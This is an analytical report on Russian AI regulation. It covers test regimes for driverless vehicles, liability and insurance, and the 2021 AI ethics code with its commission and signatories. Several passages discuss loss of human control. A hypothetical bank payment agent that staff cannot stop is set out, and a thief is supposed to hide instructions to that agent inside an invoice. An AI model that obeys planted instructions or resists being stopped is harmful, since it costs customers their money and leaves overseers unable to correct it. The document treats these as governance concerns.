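Delivery robots got their own three-year regime in September 2026. By its end, up to 12,000 of them may be in use and have covered a combined 10.8 million km, according to Vesti's *Роверы выходят на дороги* (2026). The draft that Коммерсантъ described limited them to 25 km/h, barred them from pavements less than a metre wide and required them to give way to pedestrians.

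Russia still has no permanent rules for driverless transport. The 2020 concept called for it to move from experiments to regular use, but a bill to allow this reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, only on 13 November 2026, BFM.ru reported in *В Госдуму внесен законопроект о правилах эксплуатации беспилотных автомобилей* (2026). Under a June draft, the vehicle's owner would compensate victims and could then reclaim the money from the manufacturer or the service firm, according to Коммерсантъ. Victims would not have to prove whose software or repair had failed.

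### Insurance and the investigation of harm

Law 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 requires companies in a test regime to insure their liability for harm to people's lives, health or property, or to organisations' property. The law also requires a commission to examine the circumstances of any harm and issue an opinion, which helps establish who is responsible.

In December 2021 Putin told the government to clarify who is responsible for harm from AI in these regimes and to develop a common approach to insurance. By the time the law passed, Yandex's regime for driverless cars was already more than two years old. Individual programmes could set their own conditions in the meantime, but the regimes were permitted before a general duty applied to them.

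Insurance helps victims directly, since an injured pedestrian can collect even if a small developer goes bankrupt. It may also prevent some accidents, if insurers charge careless companies more. The 2020 drafters also favored insurance because they expected it to speed up the introduction of robots, and they suggested it as an alternative to other forms of regulation. Putin's November 2026 proposal to insure against the mistakes of AI agents would extend insurance beyond test regimes.

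The commission could matter more for safety in the long run, because an investigation can reveal why a system failed. But Neznamov and colleagues describe its task as finding the responsible party, which is narrower than working out what other developers should change. Both duties apply only inside the regimes. A company that uses similar AI outside them is subject to the ordinary liability rules, with no special commission.

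### Learning before regulating

Supporters of test regimes argue that lawmakers can't write good rules for a technology they have never seen in use. If they legislate early, they may prohibit something harmless or miss the real danger. A regime keeps mistakes small by limiting the place, the period and the companies involved. The state can then write general rules from experience.

Some legal scholars share the worry about early legislation. Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, argues in *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом* that it is premature to write AI principles into statute while the technology is growing so fast. She lists legal experiments as one of the places where the principles could be set. But she notes that developers under pressure to cut costs often treat an ethics code as a checklist,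 so she favours technical standards with penalties for violations.

The objection is that the regimes loosen protection immediately, while the lessons come later, if at all. Companies choose to join a regime, but pedestrians who meet delivery robots and patients whose anonymised records train models do not. Deineko (2024), a legal scholar at the Higher School of Economics, argues in *Контуры развития информационного законодательства в контексте документов стратегического развития Российской Федерации* that technology law should also place duties on the owners and users of AI, to prevent discrimination and other violations of constitutional rights.

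The driverless vehicle regimes give some support to both sides. The early ones were cautious, with test drivers, remote operators and a short list of places. They also replaced a near-ban, so there were no older safety rules for driverless cars to discard. But a regime that covers 46 regions or 12,000 robots is hard to call an experiment. The state has expanded both the truck and tram regimes before passing a general law, and the results it publicises are about distance, so outsiders can't easily check whether it is learning about safety.

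Industry also has a reason to want the experiments to end. Ivan Yevstifeev, a member of the upper house, complained in October 2026 that the lack of a federal law makes it harder to expand proven solutions and creates uncertainty for investors and operators. He wanted the law to divide liability clearly between owner, manufacturer and operator without creating excessive barriers for Russian developers.

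### No successor concept yet

The 2020 concept expired on 31 December 2024, and the government does not appear to have adopted a successor by early December 2026. The digital ministry worked with the AI Alliance on the August 2025 draft, which covers the years to 2030, according to www1.ru (2025). Experts and industry representatives were still discussing the draft, and other ministries had not yet approved it.

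Its principles include trust in technology, technological sovereignty, respect for human autonomy and free will, and a ban on causing harm. Another principle, absent from the 2020 concept, is to prevent the "anthropomorphisation" of AI (treating or presenting it as a person). This addition seems to reflect the arrival of chatbots, which few officials had in mind in 2020.

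## What the 2021 AI ethics code says

The 2020 concept recommended ethics codes as a lighter alternative to law. An official of Putin's administration recalled at a conference that Putin had told experts in 2020 to draw up ethical rules for AI (Pankova, 2023, *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"*). The state, universities and business then spent about a year looking for a compromise (Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues, 2021, *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*) and presented the code on 26 October 2021.

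The first part of the code sets out principles in 23 clauses, and the second covers definitions and procedure. The Russian text is the original, and *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) is a fairly close English translation. A later English edition, *AI Ethics Code*, seems to be meant for foreign signatories. It replaces references to Russian law with "national legislation" and drops two references to national priorities. All three versions use the same clause numbers.

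### Civil AI that the law does not yet cover

The code covers the creation, introduction and use of AI, but only for systems used "exclusively" for civil purposes. Read literally, this excludes a navigation model that both a delivery company and the army use. The code does cover facial recognition in a police station, because the police are not the military.

The code also covers only matters that Russian law and technical regulations have not yet settled. This avoids contradictions, but it means that any new law parliament passes on a matter overrides the code, even if the law protects people less. In a test regime for driverless trucks, for example, the regime's conditions take precedence and the code applies only to what they don't cover.

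The code addresses "AI actors", meaning people and organisations, including foreign ones, that take part in an AI system's life cycle in Russia or in relation to people there. They include developers, data suppliers, manufacturers, operators, clients, and the people who write AI standards and regulations.

### How firmly each clause is worded

The code calls its provisions "recommendations", but the drafters worded some more firmly than others. The Russian text uses *dolzhny* ("must") for the firmest duties, *sleduet* ("should") for weaker ones and *rekomenduetsya* ("is encouraged to") for the weakest. *Dolzhny* can also mean "should", and the translators usually chose that softer word. The table gives the verb for each clause's main duty.

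| Clause | Subject | Russian text | 2021 English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Human rights and freedoms as the highest value | must | should |
| 1.2 | Human autonomy and free will | must | should |
| 1.3 | Compliance with the law | must | must |
| 1.4 | Non-discrimination | must | should |
| 1.5 | Assessment of risks and humanitarian impact | is encouraged to | is encouraged to |
| 2.1 | Attention in proportion to risk | must | should |
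| 2.2 | Responsible attitude | must | should |
| 2.3 | Precaution | must | should |
| 2.4 | No harm | must not | should not |
| 2.5 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | is encouraged to | is encouraged to |
| 2.6 | Data protection | must | must |
| 2.7 | Information security | must | should |
| 2.8 | Voluntary certification | may | can |
| 2.9 | Cooperation on strong AI | is encouraged to | is encouraged to |
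| 2.9 | State control over the use of strong AI | must | should |
| 3.1 | Human supervision | should | should |
| 3.2 | Human responsibility for outcomes | must | must |
| 4.1 | Use for the stated purpose | must | must |
| 4.2 | Promotion of safe and ethical AI | must | should |
| 5.1–6.2 | Fair comparisons, skills, cooperation and public information | is encouraged to | mostly is encouraged to |

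Human supervision is the only principle with the middle grade. By contrast, clause 4.2 says that AI actors *must* encourage the development of safe and ethical AI, taking national priorities into account. Read literally, the code gives signatories a firmer duty to promote AI than to supervise it, though probably nobody intended this.

### Autonomy and the right to know

Clause 1.2 requires AI actors to take the measures needed to preserve people's autonomy and free will in making decisions, their right to choose, and their intellectual abilities. While creating a system, they must also forecast how it could harm people's cognitive abilities, and must not develop systems that "purposefully" cause such harm.

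This clause is more about what AI does to people's minds than about whether people can stop a machine. The word "purposefully" narrows it a lot. An app designed to keep children hooked might breach it, but a homework assistant that makes pupils worse at writing as a side effect would not, even if its developer had forecast this. The Alliance's November 2025 draft annex on AI in education calls for a procedure for experts to evaluate AI's effects on people, and acknowledges that long-term effects are hard to assess.

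Clause 2.5 encourages AI actors to tell users that they are dealing with an AI when this affects human rights or critical areas of life. It also encourages them to let users end the interaction. Under this clause, a hospital chatbot should tell a patient describing symptoms that it is a chatbot, but a shop's chatbot does not have to tell a customer asking about opening hours. In the questions and answers on the code's website, *AI Ethics Code*, the commission that oversees the code calls disclosure desirable but opposes requiring it in every case, because it is sometimes unjustified and the use of AI is sometimes already obvious.

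### Risk, precaution and harm

Clause 1.5 encourages AI actors to assess the risks of using a system, including its social consequences and its "humanitarian impact", meaning its effect on human rights and freedoms. It also encourages them to monitor these risks over the long term and to allow for the complexity of the system's behaviour. For critical applications, the code welcomes an assessment by a neutral third party or an official body, but only "in special cases" and only if it doesn't harm the system's performance, its information security or the developer's trade secrets. A developer could easily use one of these conditions to refuse an outside assessment.

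The risk-based approach in clause 2.1 is firmer. AI actors must pay attention to ethics in proportion to the level of risk. They judge that level by considering known and possible risks, how likely a threat is, and how large it could become in the short and long term. This wording leaves room for catastrophic risks that are unlikely but enormous, because it considers scale as well as likelihood. The clause doesn't explain how to combine likelihood and scale, and only encourages AI actors to develop a method for doing so.

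Under the code, precautions must match the assessed risk, but the assessment is optional. If a company never assesses its system, there is no risk level to compare its precautions against, so it is hard to show that it did too little.

Clause 2.1 also covers decisions about using AI that matter to society and the state. It requires a scientific forecast of their social and economic consequences and a study of possible changes in society's values, "taking into account national priorities". Presumably officials make most of these decisions. The reference to national priorities could allow them to accept a risk to catch up with other countries, though it could equally support caution.

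Clause 2.3, on precaution, requires AI actors to take steps to prevent or limit any "morally unacceptable" consequences of their work that they can reasonably foresee. This resembles the legal concept of negligence, under which people answer for harm they should have foreseen. It is weaker than the precautionary principle in environmental policy, which calls for action against serious harm even while the science is uncertain. The difference matters most for loss of control, because experts disagree about how likely it is, and a developer who sincerely thought it far-fetched could say it was not reasonably foreseeable.

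The code doesn't define "morally unacceptable" either. AI actors are supposed to work out what it means from the code's provisions and procedures, such as its ethics officers and commissions.

Clause 2.4 says AI actors must not allow anyone to use AI for the purpose of harming people's life, health or property, or the environment. It also says any use of a system "capable of purposefully causing harm" is unacceptable, and it counts design, development and testing as use. The later English edition uses the word "prohibited" instead. The clause is stricter than the similar passage in the 2020 concept, which applied only "as a general rule".

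It isn't clear whether the ban refers to the user's purpose or the system's own. If it means the user's, it covers far too much, since almost any capable chatbot could help a fraudster write convincing letters. Hardly any developer of civil AI sets out to build a system whose purpose is to hurt people, so a ban based on the system's own purpose would cover very little. It would also miss most cases of loss of control, the same gap as in the 2020 concept.

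### Human supervision and responsibility

Under clause 3.1, AI actors should provide "comprehensive" human supervision of any AI system, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose. They could do this, for example, by recording people's significant decisions throughout the system's life cycle or by keeping logs of what the system does. Such records help investigators afterwards but don't stop a system while it is doing something wrong.

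The second half of the clause goes further, saying that AI actors should ensure that a person can cancel or prevent a system's socially and legally significant decisions and actions at any stage, "where reasonably applicable". The 2019 strategy had only noted that people may cancel a neural network's results. The code says AI actors should preserve this power, and extends it to actions.

The qualification at the end is a weakness because the code doesn't specify who judges what is reasonable. A company could argue, for instance, that human intervention would be too slow in high-speed trading, although speed also makes errors there more expensive. According to Abramova and colleagues, China's AI ethics code, published a month earlier, lets people refuse to deal with AI and suspend its operation at any time.

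The code is firmer on responsibility. Under clause 3.2, AI actors must not hand an AI system "responsible moral choice" or responsibility for its own decisions. A human must always answer for all the consequences of the system's work. But the clause defines this human as an individual *or a legal entity*, so a company can fill the role without any particular employee being responsible. The code also encourages AI actors to settle how responsibility is divided among those who built, supplied and ran the system.

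Under this rule, "the computer did it" is not an excuse. The rule may also make companies more careful, because they expect to answer for any damage. But responsibility doesn't guarantee control, since a company can be fully responsible for a system that nobody can stop. After a large enough disaster, there might also be nobody left who could pay for the damage.

### Clause 2.9: strong AI and self-improvement

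Clause 2.9 is titled "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems". In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design, then uses its greater ability to improve itself again. Researchers worry that this process could become too fast for people to supervise.

The drafters may have taken the phrase from the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 from a 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with the risks of AI and other technologies. One of them calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve themselves recursively. Clause 2.9 contains no such measures and mentions self-improvement only in its heading.

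**What AI actors are encouraged to do.** The first sentence encourages AI actors to cooperate in finding and checking information about ways of creating "so-called universal ('strong')" AI systems, and in preventing the threats these systems may pose. For example, a laboratory that heard a competitor had found a credible route to strong AI might check the report and warn others.

The 2021 English version omits the word "information", so AI actors seem to be verifying methods of creating strong AI, which sounds more like a research programme than monitoring for danger. The later edition restores the word. The purpose is somewhat ambiguous even in Russian, because knowing how to build strong AI is useful both to those who want to prevent it and to those who want to build it first, and the national strategy had made creating it an aim of basic research. The clause doesn't name anyone who should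 receive the information.

The clause's second sentence states that the question of using strong AI technologies "must be under the control of the state". Both English versions use "should" instead of "must". No other principle in the code reserves a decision to the state in this way.

The sentence covers the *use* of strong AI but not its development. A company could train a strong AI and let it improve itself in the laboratory before the state's control began. This is a serious gap, because recursive self-improvement is part of development, and a system might escape its makers' control before anyone had officially put it to use. The code could have avoided the problem by listing design, development and testing, as it does in clause 2.4.

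State control also doesn't guarantee human control over the machine. A ministry could approve, or even own, a system that its operators can't switch off. It would take a law, rather than a voluntary code, to give officials the power to inspect a laboratory or refuse a permit. At most, the clause records that the signatories accept a deciding role for the state, which might make it harder for them to object if parliament later wrote such a law.

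The clause does not define "strong AI". Under the second part of the code, terms have the meanings given in Russian legislation, strategic planning documents and technical regulations. "Strong AI" therefore presumably has the national strategy's broad meaning of AI that thinks and adapts as a person does, which gives developers no test to apply. A model that drafts contracts, writes software and summarises medical records solves various problems, but people could disagree about whether it thinks.

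The strategy doesn't define recursive self-improvement, so it is unclear whether the term covers a company that has a model write code for training its successor while engineers approve each step. The clause also doesn't specify what counts as a threat or what form the state's control should take. The later English edition changes "strong" to "general" and refers to international rules for its definitions, although general AI has no agreed international definition.

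Clause 2.9 still goes further than the 2019 strategy, because it attributes the threats to strong AI systems themselves rather than to the changes around them. Those threats could include loss of control, though the clause doesn't describe it.

### A bank's payment agent under the code

Suppose a bank that has signed the code offers its customers an AI agent that pays bills, moves spare cash into savings and sends money to other people. This is a civil use, so the code applies, except where the law regulates payments, banking secrecy and personal data. The bank and the company that built the model are AI actors. The customer is arguably one too, because they receive a service.

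Before launch, the bank is encouraged to assess the risks (1.5). Suppose it finds that the agent sometimes pays forged invoices. The danger is now foreseeable, and emptying a pensioner's account is surely morally unacceptable, so the bank must take steps against it (2.3), such as capping the size of transfers or delaying the first payment to a new recipient. It must also give the agent the greatest possible protection against outside interference (2.7), since a thief might hide instructions to the agent in the text of an invoice.

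The code encourages the bank to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI and to let them end the interaction (2.5), at least if money counts as a critical area of life. It also encourages the bank to explain the agent's limitations (6.1). An agent offered for paying bills must not start buying shares (4.1).

Supervision is the hardest part. A transfer is a legally significant action, so a person should be able to cancel or prevent it where this is reasonable (3.1). Money sent by instant transfer often can't be recovered, so only prevention would help much. Two banks could both claim to comply even if one held every large payment until the customer confirmed it and the other relied on logs, arguing that constant confirmations defeat the purpose of an agent.

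If money disappears, a person or company must answer for it (3.2), but the code doesn't specify whether that is the bank, the developer or the customer who gave a careless instruction. It only encourages the parties to settle this.

The worst case is an agent that the bank's staff can't stop. The ban on harmful systems (2.4) probably doesn't apply, because the agent isn't trying to harm anyone. Clause 2.9 would apply only if the agent counted as strong AI. The supervision clause fits best, but it doesn't require the bank to test its means of stopping the agent.

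Russia's central bank has since given banks more specific advice in its own code for the financial market, which is also voluntary and was announced in *Five principles for using AI* (2025). The code recommends that customers be able to deal with an employee instead of the AI and have an employee review the AI's decisions. Employees should control the decisions of any AI with a high risk rating. They should also be able to take over important functions if the AI is temporarily unavailable. Having employees ready to take over would make it easier for a bank to switch off a misbehaving agent.

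In June 2026 the central bank turned to payments. The Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) says a human employee should confirm operations that AI carries out automatically in critical processes when the risk to information security is high. The recommendations themselves are a little looser, calling for a person to validate the *results* of operations the AI has carried out and to be able to change them, so the check could come after the money has left. The bank using the AI also rates the risk itself, based on factors such as how many customers the AI serves and how much the bank could lose.

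This is still much closer to a usable rule than anything in the Alliance's code, because it specifies the kind of operation and puts a person in the process. It seems likely to remain advice for now. In May 2026 the central bank concluded that soft regulation would be one of the main directions for AI in finance (Bank of Russia, *AI in finance*, 2026).

### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* on 23 November 2021, four weeks after Russia presented its code. All 193 member states, including Russia, approved it. Pankova reports that the executive secretary of Russia's UNESCO commission later said Russia had begun implementing the Recommendation through the code before UNESCO adopted it. This is plausible, since UNESCO spent two years preparing the text and the two documents have much in common. Both are voluntary, use the term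 "AI actors" and cover the whole life cycle of a system. Under both, people or organisations remain responsible for what AI does.

The main difference is that the Russian code asks companies and other organisations to regulate themselves, while UNESCO mostly asks states to act, including by passing laws where necessary. UNESCO also calls for audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers, which companies cannot be trusted to impose on themselves. The Russian code includes risk assessment but does not mention whistle-blowers.

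UNESCO also specifies more clearly when a human has to decide. Where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death, "final human determination should apply". For the bank's agent, this would probably mean that a person approves any large instant transfer, even if that is inconvenient for the bank. UNESCO also opposes using AI for social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour) or mass surveillance. The Russian code has no such rule, although it covers police systems.

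The two texts differ on discrimination as well. Under clause 1.4 of the Russian code, AI actors must check that their algorithms and data don't lead to *intentional* discrimination. Most bias in software is unintentional, as when a hiring program picks up a bias from a company's past choices. The code encourages developers to look for discrimination more generally, but also exempts openly declared rules that treat groups of users differently. UNESCO wants AI actors to make all reasonable efforts to avoid biased outcomes, whatever their cause, and wants victims to have an effective remedy.

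The Russian code is more explicit about strong AI than UNESCO's Recommendation, which has no provision on recursive self-improvement or on AI with general human abilities. The closest passage in the Recommendation says that AI could in the long term challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency", which concerns how people see themselves more than whether they can keep control.

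## How companies join the ethics code and what the commission does

Organisations that sign the ethics code elect the commission that oversees it. By April 2026 the code had 1,294 signatories, according to its website, *AI Ethics Code*.

### Drafting and signing

After Putin's instruction of December 2020, the AI Alliance hosted the drafting of the code with the economy ministry and the Analytical Center, a research body that serves the government. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said about 500 experts were involved, according to HSE University (the Higher School of Economics), whose lawyers took part. The code was also discussed at the Civic Chamber, a consultative body, and in the upper house of parliament.

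The signing ceremony in October 2021 took place at the news agency TASS, during a forum subtitled "The Beginning of Trust". HSE University named 17 signatories. Eight were companies, including Sber, Yandex, the internet company VK, the telecoms operator MTS and Rosatom. Nearly all the others were universities and research institutes.

Chernyshenko wanted the code to make citizens feel confident that their rights were protected. Tatiana Matveeva, who heads the information technology department in Putin's administration, said that signing it would help Russian developers bring their products to international markets. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* reported that the code would become part of the federal AI project and of the state's strategy for the information society, although this did not make it binding.

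Companies were slow to join the code at first. According to *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021), a notice from the software trade association RUSSOFT, at least 100 companies were expected to join by the end of the year. After the AI Journey conference that autumn, about 30 had joined.

### Applying to join

An organisation can apply by letter, email, online form or a state electronic signature service. Under the commission's 2022 statute, the application is only a declaration of intent, and membership begins when the commission approves it. The commission can also refer an applicant for wider discussion.

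The statute sets no entry test, so applicants don't have to describe their AI systems, submit a risk assessment or show that a person can overrule the software. A company that builds large models sends in the same form as one that has bought a single chatbot. After the commission approves an applicant, its staff have one working day to publish the names of the organisation and its ethics officer in a public register.

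The main practical duty is to appoint that officer. The later English edition of the code, *AI Ethics Code*, encourages signatories to do this on joining or within two months. They may also set up an internal ethics commission for difficult cases. In return, they can vote for the members of the central commission and help draft its recommendations.

Signing may also bring a material benefit. The code allows others to consider a signature when they grant support measures or otherwise deal with the signatory, but it doesn't name any grant or tender where this applies. If ministries did favour signatories, the code would gain some force, since a firm would have something to lose by leaving. However, firms would also have a reason to sign that has nothing to do with ethics.

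### The ethics officer

Under draft model rules from October 2023, the officer is an employee of the signatory. Management may appoint the officer directly or arrange an election. The officer trains colleagues, monitors compliance from design to operation, runs a channel for reporting violations and reports to management at least once a year. Companies may adapt the rules to their structure.

The officer may recommend changes and ask departments for information, but not for state or commercial secrets. The exception for commercial secrets could cover a lot at an AI company, where test results and training details are often confidential. The officer may also report a likely violation to the central commission. According to a note in the margin, it is "desirable" for the employment contract to protect the officer from discipline for reporting.

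Suppose the bank's ethics officer learns that staff can't reliably stop the payment agent. She can ask for the test results, advise management to delay the launch and, if management refuses, write to the commission. She can't delay the launch herself. Management can remove her before her term ends, for instance for failing to carry out her tasks, and then has 30 working days to inform the commission. The post is useful because it gives someone inside the company a reason to ask awkward questions, but her independence depends on the employer she is supposed to check.

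### When a signatory breaks the code

The commission can ask a signatory for information. If it concludes that the signatory has violated the code, it can propose exclusion to a supervisory board of state bodies, business, experts and religious organisations. Grounds for deleting a name from the register include a violation, the signatory's own request and the closure of the organisation.

The statute provides no milder penalty than expulsion, such as a warning, a published finding or a deadline for fixing the system. The commission therefore has to either do very little or expel a member, and many of its people work for member companies. An expelled company could keep selling the same product. The statute also has no procedure for hearing a complaint, so it is unclear who must prove what, or whether the accused company may reply.

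A signatory that repeatedly withholds information without good reason faces even less. The commission's staff may ask it to replace its ethics officer.

Under its statute, the commission doesn't consider how the executive, parliament, the courts, inspectorates or the central bank apply the code. The code covers police use of facial recognition, for example, but the commission won't examine that use. The exclusion also applies to state bodies that have signed the code. The government of the Sverdlovsk region joined in October 2024, according to the AI Alliance's *The signing ceremony of the AI Code of Ethics was held* (2024), but the commission has no power to review its conduct.

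### Who sits on the commission

The commission must have an odd number of members, at least seven, balanced between business on one side and science and civil society on the other. The signatories' ethics officers elect the members for two-year terms, with no limit on re-election. Members meet at least once a quarter and decide by simple majority. The AI Alliance provides the secretariat, which prepares the meetings, keeps the minutes, runs the votes and maintains the register.

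In July 2024 the officers re-elected Andrey Neznamov as chairman (AI Alliance, 2024). He is a managing director at Sberbank, a company whose models the code is meant to govern. He was also one of the three Sberbank employees who assessed how far the government had carried out the 2020 concept.

In April 2026 the website listed 23 members. They included employees of Yandex, MTS and the mobile operator VimpelCom, a deputy head of the Alliance, academics from at least six universities, a representative of the Russian bar and a researcher from Moscow's health department. Going by their listed jobs, none of them represents consumers, patients or workers, so the people most likely to suffer from a bad system have no vote of their own. The academics and the lawyer may well speak up for them.

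### The working groups and what they have produced

Seven working groups do much of the commission's work. Four cover specific fields: medicine, education, justice, and journalism and mass communications. A fifth, led by Yandex's Alexander Krainov, collects examples of good practice. The sixth develops a method for assessing risks and effects on people, which the code encourages but doesn't supply. The seventh sets criteria for compliance and assesses whether signatories meet them. Its members come from universities and foundations, but also from Sberbank and the software company Naumen, so signatories are partly assessing their own compliance.

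None of the groups deals with strong AI, even though clause 2.9 encourages signatories to cooperate on preventing potential threats from it. The risk group could take up the subject, but its stated task is general.

The commission published its first recommendation on self-driving cars in 2023, under the heading of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to save when a crash is unavoidable. Later recommendations covered the transparency of algorithms and digital imitations of people. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) also lists guidance on recommender systems, a separate ethics code for health care, and declarations on generative AI, general-purpose robots and the responsible export of technology.

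The longest document is the White Paper on AI ethics, which the Alliance presented at the AI Journey conference in 2024. More than 90 experts contributed to it. It covers 42 ethical problems, with practical cases and possible approaches for developers, regulators and users. Signatories can use it as a reference, but it gives them no new duties.

The code also allows for a public collection of the "best and/or worst" examples of how organisations handled ethical problems. The worst examples could be more useful because they would show other developers what to avoid, as accident reports do in aviation. But the code does not require anyone to collect them, and companies have little reason to report their own failures to a group that includes their competitors. The Alliance has been more willing to give praise, and held its second AI ethics awards in 2024.

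### How many have signed

The totals below come from the code's website and from Alliance announcements, including *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2023), *New entrants join the AI Code of Ethics* (2024) and *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025).

| Date | Total signatories | Foreign signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | about 30 | not given |
| September 2023 | over 200 | not given |
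| May 2024 | over 380 | 27 |
| September 2024 | 820 | 27 |
| June 2025 | over 900 | over 80 |
| April 2026 | 1,294 | not given |

On 18 September 2024, 423 organisations signed the code at a technology congress, making up more than half of the 820 signatories the code had that month. Apparently nearly all of them joined through two trade associations, RUSSOFT and the Association of Laboratories for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. They became "associate signatories". According to the AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024), this means they declare support for the code but don't take part in the system of ethics officers or in the commission's work. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) repeats the total of 820 from a government AI centre but doesn't mention associate status.

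Global Digital Forum describes the officers as the distinctive feature of the Russian model and writes that every signatory appoints one. That can't be right for the associates, who made up about half of the total at the time. It is also unclear whether each company in the two associations decided to join or only belonged to an association that did.

The lists of named signatories give a better idea of how many take part fully. The Russian list of October 2025 has 453 entries and the foreign list of June 2025 has 84. The combined 537 is about two-fifths of the total the website gave six months after the Russian list. Associates probably account for most of the difference, since three more associations joined in September 2025. The named lists are also slightly too long, because Rosatom's technical academy appears twice in the Russian one and at least four foreign organisations are also listed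 twice.

Roughly 70 entries on the Russian list are universities, colleges, schools or research institutes. The list also includes large state companies such as Gazprom, Russian Railways and the bank VTB, several hospitals, the Volgograd regional puppet theatre and the city's planetarium. No federal ministry appears, although the government's Analytical Center does. The list had 325 entries in November 2024, and most of the organisations added over the next eleven months were small private companies.

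All four leading developers of Russian foundation models have signed the code. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) names them as Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS. Their signatures matter more than the other 1,290 for risks from the most capable Russian models. T-Bank was the last of the four to sign, in October 2024, according to the AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum* (2024).

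### Foreign signatories and the Foreign Ministry

The first large group of foreign organisations, 15 companies, signed the code at the Russia–Africa forum in 2023. Four Belarusian organisations joined later that year, and six more in October 2024. Most Belarusian signatories are state universities and institutes, but they also include Sber's subsidiary bank there. The foreign list had 42 entries by November 2024 and 51 by April 2025.

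The largest single group joined at the Global Digital Forum in Nizhny Novgorod in June 2025, when 33 organisations from 22 countries signed.

| Region | Countries of the June 2025 signatories |
|---|---|
| Africa (10) | Burundi, Congo, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda |
| Asia (8) | Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Iraq, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia |
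| Europe (3) | Portugal, Serbia, United Kingdom |
| Latin America (1) | Cuba |

Most of the signatories are small technology firms, consultancies, charities, universities and business associations. A few are official bodies, such as the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute and a communications ministry, apparently Syria's. The list has no leading foreign AI developer and nobody from the United States or China, where most of the strongest models come from. A British signatory is a company called v-office, so its signature is not evidence of British policy. Neznamov took the signing as proof of "global demand for ethical standards in AI", but the list supports a more modest reading.

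Still, the foreign signatories give Russia a network of contacts in countries that had little part in writing the Western and Chinese rules. Some of them sit on an International Expert Council on AI ethics, which had 40 members from 23 countries in April 2026. Saudi consultant Fadwa AlBawardi and Russian academic Sergey Kladko lead it jointly. The council is preparing a document on how different cultures interpret shared ethical principles.

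The Foreign Ministry's part is mainly diplomatic. In December 2021 Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov praised the AI ethics committee of Russia's UNESCO commission and also mentioned the new national code, according to TASS's *Lavrov noted Russia’s success in promoting AI ethics at UNESCO*. The ministry has since hosted a meeting of the committee. Its university, MGIMO, was among the code's first signatories, and the head of MGIMO's AI centre, Anna Abramova, co-chairs the commission's risk group.

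At the end of 2025 the ministry's board discussed how to defend Russia's approaches to AI in international negotiations, particularly in two new United Nations bodies on AI. Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025) doesn't mention the ethics code in connection with this discussion. But a code with signatories on several continents is useful to diplomats who want to show that Russia helps write the rules. Russian business has a similar interest. RUSSOFT's president, Valentin Makarov, described his association's signature as proof that Russian industry was ready for partnerships and common AI standards with the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and China.

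### Has the code changed anything?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a company changing a product because of the code, or of the commission upholding a complaint or expelling a signatory. Every Russian organisation on the November 2024 list was still on it in October 2025.

People can use a form on the code's website to report unethical uses of AI to the commission, and are promised a reply. But the commission publishes only the most important and most frequent questions with its answers, and these are general. For example, on whether we can trust information from generative AI, the commission advises checking it and looking for the original sources. Someone unfairly rejected by a signatory's hiring program would learn nothing there about how the commission had handled similar cases.

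Despite this silence, the code may have had some effect. Companies may have acted on the recommendations, and an ethics officer who talks her employer out of a harmful feature leaves no public trace. But with more than a thousand signatories and five years of rapid change in AI, we would expect at least one serious dispute if anyone were checking compliance closely. The commission must write a yearly report on how signatories apply the code, which might settle the matter, but under the statute the report goes to the supervisory board and nobody has to publish it.

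Politicians do cite the code. In September 2026, according to the state broadcaster RT, Chernyshenko told a youth festival audience that under the code, humans must remain responsible for decisions based on AI's recommendations. Such statements may help spread the idea, but they are weak evidence of what companies do.

### Voluntary rules or law

Critics argue that voluntary codes can take the place of regulation, because they make companies look responsible and reduce the pressure for a law, even though nobody can enforce the companies' promises. The Russian code is open to this criticism because it applies only to matters the law does not cover, and for a long time the law did not cover most of AI. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that developers had to follow rules on personal data and content, but no statute addressed the AI industry itself until 2026.

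The code's vague wording makes the problem worse and may also help to explain the lack of expulsions. In August 2022 Ludmila Bogatyreva, of the communications agency Polylog, complained that many of the code's phrases make its rules unclear. She cited the "reasonably applicable" condition in the clause on human supervision, according to TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*.

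The Alliance and its supporters reply that voluntary rules adapt faster than law and build trust. On the day of the signing, Anna Serebryanikova, president of Russia's Big Data Association, told TASS that regulation should stay flexible and that self-regulation was therefore an important tool. She added that companies and government needed to back the declaration with practical work, and that codes alone would hardly improve people's lives.

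The commission's record partly supports the argument about speed. It issued guidance on generative AI and digital imitations of people while the successor to the 2020 concept was still a draft. The medical code shows that it can also tailor rules to one field. But a flexible rule is better than a rigid one only if companies follow it, and the commission has published little to show that they do.

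It is harder to accept the website's claim that the code is a source of trust in AI for users, society and government. A signature can justify trust if careless companies find it harder to get or keep than careful ones do. But anyone can sign, almost nothing is required of them, and nobody seems to have lost the status, so a customer learns very little from seeing a company's name on the list. Outside audits, or even one well-explained expulsion, would make the signature more informative.

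A better defence of the code is that Russia has only four main AI developers, and they depend heavily on the state. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets, all four need its licences, contracts and goodwill. A phone call from an official might therefore achieve what a fine does elsewhere, and both sides can refer to the code. But this pressure works only when officials want to apply it, and they also want these companies to catch up with foreign rivals.

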